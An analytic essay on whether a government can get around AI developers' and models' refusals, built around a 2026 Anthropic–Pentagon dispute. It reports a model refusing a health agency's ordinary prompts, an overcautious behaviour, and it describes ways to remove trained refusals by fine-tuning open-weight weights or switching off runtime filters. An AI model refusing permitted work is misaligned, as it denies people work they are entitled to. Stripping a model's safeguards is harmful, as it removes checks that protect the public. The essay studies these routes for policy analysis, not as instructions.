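# Government-built and government-tuned AI models as a way around developers' refusals

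## Kinds of refusal and the ways a government can get a model anyway

The United States government gets its most capable AI models from private companies. Most of these are large language models, which learn from enormous collections of text and can then write, summarise, analyse data and operate other software. A company may decline to sell a model to the government, or may sell it on condition that officials not use it for certain work. The model itself may also decline an official's request. In each case the government can look for a substitute, meaning any model it uses in place of one it could not get or could not use as it wished. Whether refusal achieves anything depends on what the substitute can do and how much of the original refusal still applies to it.

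A US agency that wants to analyse bulk data on Americans can buy much of it. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, pointed out that the law lets the government purchase detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. (Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models; the Department of War is the current administration's name for the Department of Defense.) US agencies regard data from commercial brokers as publicly available information, according to a 2022 intelligence report described by The Spokesman-Review. AI reduces the labour of analysing this data, because software can now combine records that each reveal little into a picture of a person's whole life, and do it for very large numbers of people.

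In February 2026, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, pushed Anthropic for permission to collect and process commercial data, including location records and browsing histories, according to The Decoder's account of New York Times reporting. The Atlantic's version also listed credit card transactions and people's questions to chatbots. Anthropic refused. Just Security reported the Pentagon's position that law and department policy already bar mass surveillance of Americans, so the contract did not need to. Anthropic's refusal was limited, however. EPIC, a privacy group, cited a New Yorker story suggesting that the company accepted the use of its models on communications gathered under Section 702, a foreign-intelligence law under which the government also collects Americans' messages.

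### Weights, and the machines that hold them

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, a computer compares the model's guesses with real text, adjusts the weights to improve the guesses, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Training from scratch, which starts with random weights, is expensive. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, a 2024 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists huge datasets, costly chips and skilled staff among the requirements. By then, the leading companies had spent tens of billions of dollars developing and running frontier models, the most capable general models of their day.

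Fine-tuning is further training that starts from finished weights. It takes far less data and computing than training a model from scratch, and it can teach a model a new subject or a new way of responding. Developers use this kind of training to make a raw model helpful and to teach it which requests to decline. The learned refusals are therefore spread through the same weights as the model's knowledge of chemistry or Arabic, so no one can remove them by deleting a line of code.

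The developer of a closed model, such as Claude or OpenAI's GPT-4, keeps the weights, and customers send their requests to a server. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can inspect, run and alter the models. CSIS gives Llama, Mistral and Qwen as examples.

A classified network has no link to the public internet, so the model has to run on machines inside the secure environment. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, describes how this worked for Claude. Anthropic's technical role ended once it handed the model over to the department or a main contractor, and after that it could not see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Anthropic had told a federal appeals court in April that it had no "kill switch", as reported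 in Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). The details come from Anthropic's head of public-sector work, who had an obvious interest in them, but the government, which had argued the opposite, in the end offered nothing to rebut him.

A developer can still be involved in a classified deployment. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a service for classified environments that runs only in the cloud, with OpenAI operating and updating the safety software and cleared OpenAI staff working alongside the users. The hosting arrangement, rather than the classification, therefore determines who can see the prompts or step in.

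### Four layers of refusal

**Supplier refusal** is a company's decision not to sell to a government, or to sell only with limits on use. Management can reverse it in an afternoon. A government can also pressure the company by threatening its other business or invoking a law that compels production. How long this takes depends on how quickly the company gives in or the courts rule.

**Usage terms** are the contract clauses that set out what the customer may and may not do. Both sides have to agree to any change, and the time this takes varies widely. OpenAI announced its Pentagon agreement on February 28, 2026, and by March 2 had added language against surveilling Americans through commercially acquired data. Amodei and Michael traded emails and drafts from December 2025 to March 2026 without reaching an agreement. A large buyer can also refuse to do business unless the developer removes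 such terms. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that "any lawful use" language be added to all the department's AI contracts within 180 days.

A usage term does not physically prevent a prohibited use. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon "a purely contractual limit", which the company had no technical means to enforce and no direct way to check. An official willing to break the contract could have done so immediately. The developer's remedy is to end the contract, but it first has to find out about the breach.

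**Runtime filters** are programs around the model that scan prompts or answers and block some of them. They are the easiest technical layer to remove, because whoever runs the servers can switch them off without retraining the model. Governments and developers therefore bargain over who controls them. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, while Google agreed to adjust its settings at the government's request, according to reporting by The Information cited in Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, publicly called his employer's terms "shameful", citing the promise to modify filters and the lack of a veto over how the government uses the model.

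**Trained refusal** is a model's learned tendency to decline requests. It is stored in the weights, so moving the model to a secret network does not remove it. Only someone who has the weights and is willing to retrain them, with permission or without it, can do that. For a closed model, that usually means the developer. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that Claude models can't be updated like ordinary software and that Anthropic has to train a new model to replace the old one. Cloud providers and the Pentagon then test the replacement before approving it for use.

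The same order records a small case of a model hindering a government's work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and got refusals to some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to allow the uses the agency needed. Nobody at Anthropic had decided to refuse the CDC anything. A filter's block and a trained refusal can look much alike to a user, and neither shows what the company would have agreed to if asked.

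### Four routes to a substitute

The obvious move is to buy from **another supplier**. Installing a different model is simple, a source close to the defence software company Palantir told Scientific American (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*). The slow parts are the security reviews the model must pass before it touches a classified system and, after installation, rebuilding the workflows that staff had fitted to the old model. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, said in the same article that even Microsoft Office "takes months and months and months" to install. The delay is shorter if a government has already cleared several suppliers, and Tom's Hardware reported that the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, has called avoiding dependence on a single vendor a priority.

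A new supplier also has its own limits. If the agency with the bulk data switched to OpenAI, it would face a similar prohibition on paper. OpenAI's amended terms rule out deliberate tracking of Americans, including through purchased personal data, though the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave some room for argument about what else is allowed.

A **government version** is a commercial model that its developer has adapted for official customers. For example, Anthropic says its Claude Gov models "refuse less" when they handle classified material. Because the developer has to cooperate, this route can get a government around a model's refusals but not around a company's refusal to sell.

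With a **tuned open-weight model**, the government downloads published weights, runs them on its own machines and fine-tunes them on its own data. CSIS also saw an administrative advantage, since the Pentagon might not need to certify an outside developer before using the model in a closed environment. No seller can refuse. The licence may still forbid some uses, but the developer cannot monitor what happens on a secret network. The government does inherit whatever the developer trained into the weights, including a tendency to refuse. Fine-tuning can weaken that tendency, and anyone can measure how much remains by counting refusals over a fixed set of prompts.

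Finally, a state body can train a **state-built model** from scratch. It then answers to no outside company for the finished model and decides for itself what the model should decline, but it also bears the whole cost of training. The model can still learn some refusals from commercial models, because a team short of training data may use text those models wrote, which can contain polite refusals.

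The table shows which layers each route can remove in principle, but not how capable the resulting model is.

| Route | Supplier refusal | Usage terms | Runtime filter | Trained refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another supplier | Gone, if the new company will sell | The new company's terms replace the old ones | Depends on who controls the new company's filter | The new model has its own |
| Government version | Remains, unless the developer agrees to sell | May survive in full | The developer can remove it or hand over control | Weaker where the developer has retrained; the rest survives |
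| Tuned open-weight model | No seller to refuse | A licence may apply, with little means of enforcement | None, unless the government adds one | Comes with the base model; fine-tuning may leave part of it |
| State-built model | None for the finished model | None from outside | The government's own choice | None from a base model; some may enter through training text |

### Refusal by a developer and refusal by a model

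Arguments about AI companies and governments often confuse a company's refusal with a model's. Supplier refusal and usage terms are decisions by people at a company, while a trained refusal is a behaviour of the model. The model may refuse requests that the company would have approved (the CDC's, for example) and comply with requests for uses that the company forbids. Filters are between the two, because they act automatically but someone can change them on instruction. A government version can therefore refuse much less while the contract keeps the developer's restrictions. Claude Gov, for example, was adapted to refuse less, but its terms still barred two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

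The reverse combination appeared in a draft contract clause that the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the US government, circulated in March 2026. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) said that an AI system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the vendor's discretionary policies, but it did not require anyone to retrain the model or alter its weights. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2026) read the draft as covering filters that act while the model is running. So the vendor would have had to give up its policies and probably its filters, but the government would have accepted any refusals that came from the weights. The agency dropped the requirement from its second draft, according to the legal alert *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause*. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic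 Safeguarding of Data* (2026) dates the revision to June 17.

How far the law can compel a company also depends on this distinction. Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era statute that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) separates two demands that the threat might cover. The first is for the same Claude without the contractual limits. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thought this contestable but saw the statute's broad wording as favouring the government, which could argue that it was only changing the terms of sale for an existing product. The second is for Anthropic to retrain Claude without its safeguards. That looks much more like an order for a new product, and the regulations by default let a company reject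 an order for something it does not supply. Compelled retraining would also raise the unsettled free-speech question of whether training a model is a form of expression.

For the agency with the bulk data, the developer's refusal is almost the only obstacle. Matching a table of phone locations to a table of card payments is ordinary data work, and a model that receives the job in pieces has little information with which to judge it. Whether the result is mass surveillance depends on whose records they are and what the agency plans to do with them, and the prompt doesn't have to mention either. Retraining the model to refuse less would probably help this agency very little, while a supplier with looser terms would let it do the whole analysis.

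## The view that governments can replace any model that refuses

If a supplier with looser terms takes over the agency's analysis, Anthropic's refusal delays the agency but changes nothing for the people whose records the agency bought. Some officials and developers talk as if most refusals will end this way. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. His explanation was "We don't need it," as quoted in Fortune's *Emil Michael, the Silicon Valley exec turned Trump official* (2026).

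People who take this view rarely spell out the steps. For any one task that a company or its model has refused, the argument goes like this:

1. The government can get a substitute.
2. The substitute is good enough for the task.
3. Neither the substitute nor its supplier will refuse the task.
4. The government can bear the delay and cost of switching.
5. So the refusal changes who supplies the model, and not what the government does.

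A single substitute has to satisfy all four premises, and in late February 2026 it wasn't clear that any model did. xAI, Elon Musk's company, had agreed to let the military use its Grok models for all lawful purposes, but according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026), Grok was not a wholesale alternative to Claude. OpenAI was a more plausible replacement, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, had just told staff that he would draw the same lines as Anthropic, against mass surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons.

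Whether a government can replace a model that refuses can also depend on the task. The agency with the bulk data could probably use any of several models, but finding a flaw in an adversary's software before the adversary fixes it may require the best model available.

### The Pentagon's reasons for using several suppliers

Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, has made the fullest public case that the department can do without any one company. He began with the discovery that it depended on Anthropic. *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) described defence leaders realising this and what losing access would mean. In May, Michael told a Washington audience that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and that he could not "just turn on a few other models that easily". Defense One's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single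 AI provider, official says* (2026) reported his promise not to repeat that mistake. By then the department had deals with eight leading AI developers.

So on Michael's own account, the Pentagon could not easily replace Claude when the dispute began. The threat to use the Defense Production Act also suggests this, because a department with a good substitute ready would have had little need to force anyone. But the threat may have been a bargaining move. OPB's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026) noted that officials were threatening to blacklist Anthropic at the same time.

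The officials want several suppliers only partly because of refusals. Defence officials told Axios that they objected to a private company dictating how the government uses AI and feared Anthropic might raise questions about a deployment at a critical moment. Anthropic denies this. Such a dispute would matter much less if other models were already installed.

Michael also worries about being stuck with a model that falls behind. He said relying on one model would have been a mistake even without the dispute, because the leading developer changes from month to month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The military would also be worse off with a willing supplier whose model is mediocre.

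Models also differ in what they do well. Rand Waldron, an Oracle executive who sells cloud services to governments, expects different models to suit code generation, data analysis, supply chains and targeting. He said in comments carried by Defense One that the department wants to replace Anthropic "with four model providers".

This last reason is hard to reconcile with Michael's own claim that models are interchangeable. A few weeks after Trump's order, he said that the workflows on the four leading companies' models were very similar and that he expected "minimal" disruption. In the same talk, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO ‘pretty confident’ about life after Anthropic*, he called Claude particularly good at coding and said xAI was strong in real-time content. If Claude is better at coding, replacing it means worse performance on coding tasks, even if nobody summarising reports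 would notice. Michael answered that the models may converge over time as they learn from similar uses. MeriTalk's *DOD CTO Predicts Minimal Disruption in Anthropic Exit* adds that the department had already begun adopting alternatives, which he thought would ease the move. By September he estimated that the move was about 90% complete.

Having eight companies already cleared and under contract makes the next refusal less disruptive for the government, but it helps less if most or all of them refuse the same thing. Axios thought that shared limits at OpenAI and Google could "massively complicate" replacing Claude, and employees of both companies had signed a letter urging their executives to resist Pentagon pressure.

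### Models designed never to refuse

A willing supplier doesn't help a government if the supplier's model refuses the work. EdgeRunner AI, a company that makes language models for the military, argues that the armed forces should therefore have models of their own. Its paper, *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026), starts from the fact that military work is violent. Soldiers have to ask about weapons and understand terrorist tactics to defend against them, but ordinary commercial models have learned to treat such questions as dangerous. The paper argues that a model "must not refuse to answer" a legitimate question from a soldier.

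EdgeRunner's researchers don't think removing refusals from a finished model is good enough, because it also makes the model less accurate. They want developers to design a military model "from the ground up" and to keep the material that teaches these refusals out of post-training, the stage at which a developer shapes how a trained model behaves. They would remove only the safety behaviours that stop soldiers from carrying out a mission and keep the rest. EdgeRunner sells military models, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

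Their proposal supports the premise that a substitute need not refuse, but only for models that nobody has built yet. It also makes the other premises harder to satisfy, since a specialised model takes time and money to build and may be worse at the task than the commercial model it replaces. A model that answers every question from a soldier also can't separate "legitimate" questions from illegitimate ones for the government, so the military has to do that itself.

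OpenAI's models, the best-known substitute for Claude, may also refuse some requests. Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune (*OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*, 2026) that OpenAI's filters would reject prompts crossing its limits, and that the company might also fine-tune its models to resist such requests. OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan claimed that the deal had more safeguards than Anthropic's, saying that Anthropic had removed or reduced the usual protections in its classified models and relied mainly on its usage policy. If she is right, the Pentagon escaped a contractual limit by moving to a system that is more likely to block a request. She was defending an unpopular deal, though, and her colleague Leo Gao publicly called the extra restrictions "window dressing".

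### What would show that a premise is false

Each premise makes a factual claim about a particular task, so evidence could count against it.

| Premise | Evidence that would make it false |
|---|---|
| The government can get a substitute | Every company with a suitable model refuses the same use, and no open-weight or state-built model can do the work |
| The substitute is good enough | On the refused task itself, staff using the substitute make enough extra mistakes, or take enough extra time, to change the result |
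| Neither the substitute nor its supplier will refuse | The new contract forbids the same use and officials obey it, or the model declines enough real requests to hold up the work |
| The delay and cost are tolerable | Officials cancel, shrink or postpone the work, or keep using the old model because nothing else is ready |

General test scores alone don't show whether a substitute model is adequate for a task. A model that scores lower may still be good enough, because the task may need much less than the better model can do. The tests may also leave out a skill that the task needs, in which case the substitute could be inadequate even if the scores are equal.

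"Tolerable" is the vaguest word in the argument, because how long a delay is tolerable depends on the task. An agency building a surveillance database can wait six months and lose little, but a substitute that arrives in six months is no use to a commander who needs the analysis for a war already under way.

Statements from the two sides are weak evidence of how easily the Pentagon can replace Claude. A difficult switch could hurt Michael's reputation and his position in a lawsuit, while Anthropic has good reason to want Claude to be hard to replace. What officials did without Claude is better evidence, but much of it is secret.

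### "If I don't, someone else will"

Developers can use the same argument to explain why they sell to governments. In March 2026, Altman told OpenAI's staff that at least one other company, which he assumed would be xAI, would in effect tell the government "We'll do whatever you want". Business Today's *OpenAI's Sam Altman addresses staff over Pentagon deal* (2026) relays the remark from a CNBC report. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) gives his assumption some support. It reports that a senior official said one lab had already accepted "all lawful use" at any classification level, and that a source identified the lab as xAI.

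At the same meeting, Altman also said he hoped OpenAI would have the best models, so that the government would work with it "even if our safety stack annoys them". That hope seems to conflict with the idea that any developer can be replaced. If Grok were just as good, the Pentagon would have no reason to put up with OpenAI's filters. The two remarks can both be right if Grok is good enough to use when nothing better is available, but enough worse that officials will accept some restrictions to avoid it. In that case, a refusal would still leave the government with a worse model.

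The excuse is much older than AI. *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003), the Polish edition of the philosopher Jonathan Glover's 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", discusses a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but he argues, correctly, that somebody else will take the job if he turns it down. Glover noted that people were defending British arms sales to South Africa in the same way. He also saw that the excuse would cover hired killers and police torturers, since someone is always willing to do that work.

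Glover nevertheless found the argument hard to answer for anyone who judges actions by their consequences, as he was inclined to do. *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of Pomona College course notes, summarises his position as the view that an act that truly makes no difference isn't wrong. In his replies, he therefore mostly tries to show that the act does make a difference.

**Small differences add up.** Glover imagines a hundred armed bandits who raid a village and each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. They begin to have moral doubts, so on the next raid each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, but all hundred still go hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm, and calls this the principle of divisibility. It applies to harms that come in degrees, but not to cases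 like an election, where one more vote for a candidate who is going to lose anyway has no effect on the result.

Refusals by AI companies can have an all-or-nothing effect or a cumulative one. A government needs only one adequate and willing supplier, so refusals by three out of four companies may not affect whether it gets a model. Delay and lost quality are more like the beans in Glover's example, because each refusal may add a few weeks of work or rule out a slightly better model, and these losses can add up to something officials notice. Glover was inclined to give no weight to contributions that never reach a noticeable total.

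The divisibility argument doesn't answer the weapons scientist, whose replacement would do the whole job, so Glover considers the other effects of refusing. The scientist could do something useful instead, and his refusal might make weapons work a little less respectable among his colleagues. He could also campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Some of these effects reinforce themselves, which Glover calls a spiral. For example, when people lose confidence in a currency and sell it, their selling makes others lose confidence too.

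Glover admitted that side effects won't always favour refusal. An obscure scientist with a family to feed and no other job in prospect may influence nobody by refusing, while a refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could matter a great deal. The leading AI companies are more like Russell, because they are few and closely watched. But their refusals can influence others in either direction. Anthropic's stand drew support from employees at rival companies, but one of Axios' sources thought the fight was a useful way for the Pentagon to set the tone for its talks with the other labs.

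Glover was less persuaded by the question "What if everyone did that?" Following the philosopher David Lyons, he argued that a fair description of the scientist's choice has to include the fact that a replacement is waiting. The question then becomes what would happen if everyone took such a job whenever somebody equally qualified would otherwise take it, and the answer is again that nothing would change.

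**It still matters who does it.** Bernard Williams, another British philosopher, described a traveller who finds soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. They offer to free nineteen if he shoots one himself. Williams objected to the idea that the answer is obvious, as though it made no difference that the traveller would now be a killer, but he did not claim that the traveller should refuse. Glover finds a similar thought in Alexander Solzhenitsyn's Nobel lecture, where Solzhenitsyn says that lies may come to rule the world, but not through him. On this view, a person is responsible for what he does even if somebody else would have done it.

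Glover was not persuaded by the principle, because he thought it could lead people to keep a clear conscience while others suffered for it, and because it relied on a doubtful moral distinction between causing harm and knowingly allowing it. He added that we can admire someone for refusing and still think the refusal was a mistake.

An AI company that sides with Williams in this disagreement can accept all five steps of the replacement argument and still refuse to run the surveillance analysis, because it does not want to be the one doing it. If the company sides with Glover, its decision depends on the side effects and on whether the four premises are true.

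## The view that refusal still delays and limits a government

A refusal may do some good even if the government later finds another model for the work. The agency with the bulk data might finish its analysis six months late and with more mistakes. It might also have to pull engineers off other projects and face reporters' questions about the purpose of the work. People who defend refusal on these grounds accept that substitutes exist, but they think the government loses more by using one than the replacement argument implies.

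It can lose in four ways: delay, lower quality, higher cost and exposure.

A developer's refusal can delay a government's work while it gets another model ready. Axios reported that when the Pentagon threatened to drop Anthropic in February 2026, Claude was the only model available on the military's classified systems, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok ran only on unclassified ones. Officials who wanted a different model for a classified task had to wait for the Pentagon to clear and install it.

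A lower-quality substitute makes more mistakes or misses things the original model would have found. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, citing unnamed insiders, called Claude "vastly better for warfare" than any other model and said rivals could need months to come close. Axios gave no test results to support these opinions.

Replacing a refusing developer's model takes staff time as well as money. A senior official conceded to Axios that replacing Claude would be massively disruptive. Few people have both the skills and the security clearance to make the switch.

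Exposure means that courts, legislators or the public learn what the government wanted to do. Emil Michael's request to process Americans' commercial data became public when reporters reconstructed his failed talks with Anthropic. If the company had agreed, the permission might have stayed in a contract no outsider had read. The civil-liberties groups ACLU and CDT describe what can happen without such a dispute in their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), which accompanied their brief to a federal appeals court. After September 11, government lawyers secretly approved a warrantless wiretapping programme called StellarWind, and the public saw their legal reasoning only years later.

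A government can reveal less about its plans by asking for permission in general terms. The Pentagon formally demanded permission for "all lawful use" without naming any specific use. Its intended uses became public through leaks and Anthropic's statements.

### How much the Pentagon lost

The case for refusal is strongest when a government suffers all four effects together: it has to give up the best model for another, spend months on the change, assign scarce engineers to it, and answer unwelcome questions in public. A government that expects all this may prefer to accept the company's limits.

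Some officials seem to have felt this pressure. On March 4, five days after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label that can shut a company out of defence contracts, Michael wrote to the company that "we are very close here" to agreed language. Axios, which found the email in a court filing, also reported that some federal leaders privately still wanted Claude for warfighting and cyber defence. This suggests they didn't think any other model would do as well. But a day after the email, Michael announced that there was no active negotiation, so the pressure wasn't enough to produce a deal.

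Much of the loss also fell on work Anthropic was willing to support. The company objected to two uses and wanted to continue with the rest, which according to Amodei included intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. The Pentagon decided to remove Claude from all of it. When an analyst loses a good tool for studying foreign missiles, the loss helps the people in the surveillance database only indirectly, by giving officials a reason to accept the limits next time.

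### One refusal or three

If one developer refuses, the government can still buy the second-best model. If every frontier developer refuses, it has to use open-weight models or build its own. As an invented example, suppose three companies, A, B and C, sell models that score 90, 80 and 75 out of 100 on a government task, and the best open-weight model scores 60. The government will pay $90 million in total, split equally among the companies that sell. Each company would give up $40 million to ensure that no frontier model did this work.

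| Who refuses | Best model left | Score | What the companies get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | A's | 90 | $30 million each |
| A | B's | 80 | $45 million each for B and C, nothing for A |
| A and B | C's | 75 | $90 million for C, nothing for A and B |
| A, B and C | Open-weight | 60 | No sales, but an outcome worth $40 million to each |

A's refusal costs the government 10 points. B's costs it another 5, and C's another 15, as much as the first two together.

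But C does better by selling. If A and B refuse, C can join them and get an outcome it values at $40 million, or it can sell and collect $90 million. If A or B is already selling, C's refusal won't keep a frontier model away from the agency, so C would give up its share of the money for nothing. A and B face the same choice. All three therefore sell and earn $30 million each, although each would have been better off if all had refused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The government can also raise its offer to the last company, because that company's refusal would hurt it most.

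In the example, a company that refuses loses only the sale. Anthropic stood to lose much more, as other companies could see, because the supply-chain label also affected its business with other contractors. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Clearinghouse's summary of the appeals case, records Anthropic's evidence that cancelled contracts could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

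But selling can also lose a developer customers and staff, and C would hold out alongside A and B if those losses cost it more than $50 million. ChatGPT uninstalls surged after OpenAI made its deal, according to a TechCrunch report cited in Palazzolo's *The OpenAI and Anthropic Execs at the Center of the Pentagon Action*. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned over the agreement. OpenAI kept the contract, but within days it had added the language on commercially acquired data. If the criticism caused that change, Anthropic's refusal and the reaction to it led to a limit in a competitor's contract.

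When only one company withdraws from a government project, others can take over its work. In 2018, Google employees objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google declined to renew its part of the work. Amazon and Microsoft took it over, Nolan (2026) recalled in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*.

### The employees' letters

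Employees of Google and OpenAI tried to prevent a repeat with an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". It urged both companies' leaders to "stand together" and keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines* reported an early count of nearly 50 signatures from OpenAI and 175 from Google. By March 10 the total was almost 900. More than 100 Google AI employees wrote separately to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same limits.

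Reece (2026), in *Open letter from employees of Google and OpenAI in support of Anthropic*, reproduced a letter whose signatories believed that the Pentagon was using each company's fear that the others would give in. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote.

In the three-company example this is false. C knows that A and B will refuse, and their refusal makes its own sale so profitable. The letter's reasoning works if the companies care more about the outcome. If each valued it at $100 million instead of $40 million, C would refuse as long as it trusted A and B to refuse too, because $100 million is more than the $90 million it could earn by selling. It would still sell if either of them did. Companies in this position need assurance that the others will refuse, and a public letter might help provide it.

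OpenAI's conduct suggests that a lack of assurance wasn't the main obstacle to a united refusal. Anthropic had stated its position publicly, and OpenAI announced its own deal hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed. According to an Atlantic story relayed in Hvylya's *Nearly 100 OpenAI employees back Anthropic's red lines*, Altman was already negotiating that deal when he said that OpenAI, too, would keep its models out of autonomous weapons. He could reply that his contract kept the limits the employees wanted, so OpenAI had not broken ranks on the substance. But xAI had reportedly accepted "all lawful use" before the letter appeared, so a united refusal was already impossible.

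Another group of workers made a broader appeal, calling on executives at Google, Microsoft and Amazon to "reject the Pentagon's advances" and to tell staff about contracts with the immigration agencies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle*. Microsoft and Amazon are the two companies that took over Google's work on Maven.

### What Anthropic and the outside briefs claim

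Anthropic promised less than many of its supporters hoped for. In his February statement, Amodei did not claim that refusing would prevent either use. He wrote that the company could not "in good conscience" agree, which is close to Bernard Williams's idea that it matters who performs an act. He accepted that the department could choose other contractors, and even offered to help with a smooth handover so that military operations would not suffer, which would have reduced the delay caused by the refusal.

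The ACLU and CDT make a fuller argument for keeping limits in contracts. They think "all lawful uses" protects Americans very little, because the law has large gaps and the government interprets its own powers under it broadly. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts what agencies can demand from communications companies, but it doesn't cover purchases from data brokers. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) bought location data from phones in the United States, and its analysts needed only internal approval to search it. For nearly a decade, the National Security Agency collected records of virtually every American phone call under a law that covered records "relevant" to an investigation.

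Yet even the ACLU and CDT value Anthropic's refusal mainly as a contribution to public debate, and don't predict that it will stop the surveillance. ACLU lawyer Patrick Toomey said that Anthropic was right to speak out but that "Congress also must step up".

More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google, including Dean, filed their own brief. They called developers' restrictions an important safeguard while there is no public law on these uses, according to Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI and Google employees back Anthropic over basic human rights safeguards*. They also warned that punishing Anthropic would damage American competitiveness. A coalition that included the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the libertarian Cato Institute defended Anthropic's safeguards on free-speech grounds in EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2026). The free-speech argument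 doesn't depend on whether refusal changes anything, because a company can have a right to refuse either way.

The briefs are themselves a result of public exposure. Clearinghouse lists others from retired senior officers, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians and technology trade groups. But the appeals case was about the supply-chain label, which the court upheld in September 2026, and a win for Anthropic would not have made any surveillance illegal. When people challenge surveillance directly, according to the ACLU and CDT, the government argues that they can't show it watched them, and if that fails, it claims that the case would reveal state secrets. A dispute with a supplier can put facts on the public record that those plaintiffs could not obtain, though it may not settle whether the surveillance is legal.

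### Whether delay is worth anything if the use goes ahead

The main objection to this view is that delay achieves nothing if the government eventually gets what it wants. If an agency runs its analysis in August instead of February, the people in its database seem no better off in September.

Defenders of refusal answer that a law, an election or a court ruling may come during the delay. The value of the delay depends on how likely such a change is. If there is a 10% chance each year that Congress will ban the analysis, a six-month delay creates about a 5% chance that the ban will pass before the analysis begins. That chance is small, but it may be worth having when the analysis would cover millions of people.

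Delay gives lawmakers time to act, but the history of privacy law suggests they may not use it. The Stored Communications Act is 40 years old and still has a gap that lets the government buy records from data brokers. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government needed a warrant to obtain seven days of a person's phone-location records, but the Defense Intelligence Agency reads that decision narrowly, as not covering data it buys. Because elections have fixed dates, a delay that began in February 2026 had to last only until January 2027 for a newly elected Congress to be sitting, though nothing guarantees that a new Congress would act. The government can also use the time to sign up more suppliers.

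Delay may also prevent some harm. For surveillance this benefit is limited, because an agency can store the records it buys and analyse them later. An agency that gets a suitable model in August can still work out where people went in February. It loses only the chance to act on the information at the time, for example by identifying the organisers of a protest beforehand.

Delaying an autonomous weapon could do some good even if the government eventually gets the weapon it wants. Part of Amodei's objection was that today's models are not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a human, and he said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving them. If the models improve, a weapon that enters service two years later may kill fewer people by mistake.

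## The view that refusal leaves governments with less careful models

A government might also put the weapon into service on schedule using another company's model. If that company tested its model less thoroughly, the weapon may kill more people by mistake than it would have if the first developer had not refused.

On this view, a careful developer should take the contract and bargain over safeguards, because staying involved gives it some say over the filters, the testing and the uses it will support. If it leaves, the government turns to another supplier or an in-house team that tests less. The government then carries on with the refused use but makes more errors, and fewer outsiders know about it.

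How far a developer should accept this view depends on how likely its refusal is to stop the use, and on what it thinks is wrong with the use. Suppose an agency searches the records of 10 million people for links to terrorism. It wrongly flags 10,000 of them if it uses the careful developer's system and 30,000 if it uses the substitute. If a refusal has a probability *p* of stopping the search altogether, the expected number of people wrongly flagged after a refusal is (1 − *p*) × 30,000, which is below 10,000 only if *p* is more than two-thirds. A developer that thinks its refusal has a 10% chance of stopping the search should expect 27,000 false flags if it refuses, so it would do better to keep supplying its system.

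This sum leaves out everyone else in the database, whose lives the government has also searched. Suppose that searching one person does a hundredth of the harm of wrongly flagging one. Ten million searches then do as much harm as 100,000 false flags, so the total harm, measured in false flags, is 110,000 from staying and (1 − *p*) × 130,000 from refusing. Refusing now does less harm if *p*, the chance that it stops the search, is above about 15%.

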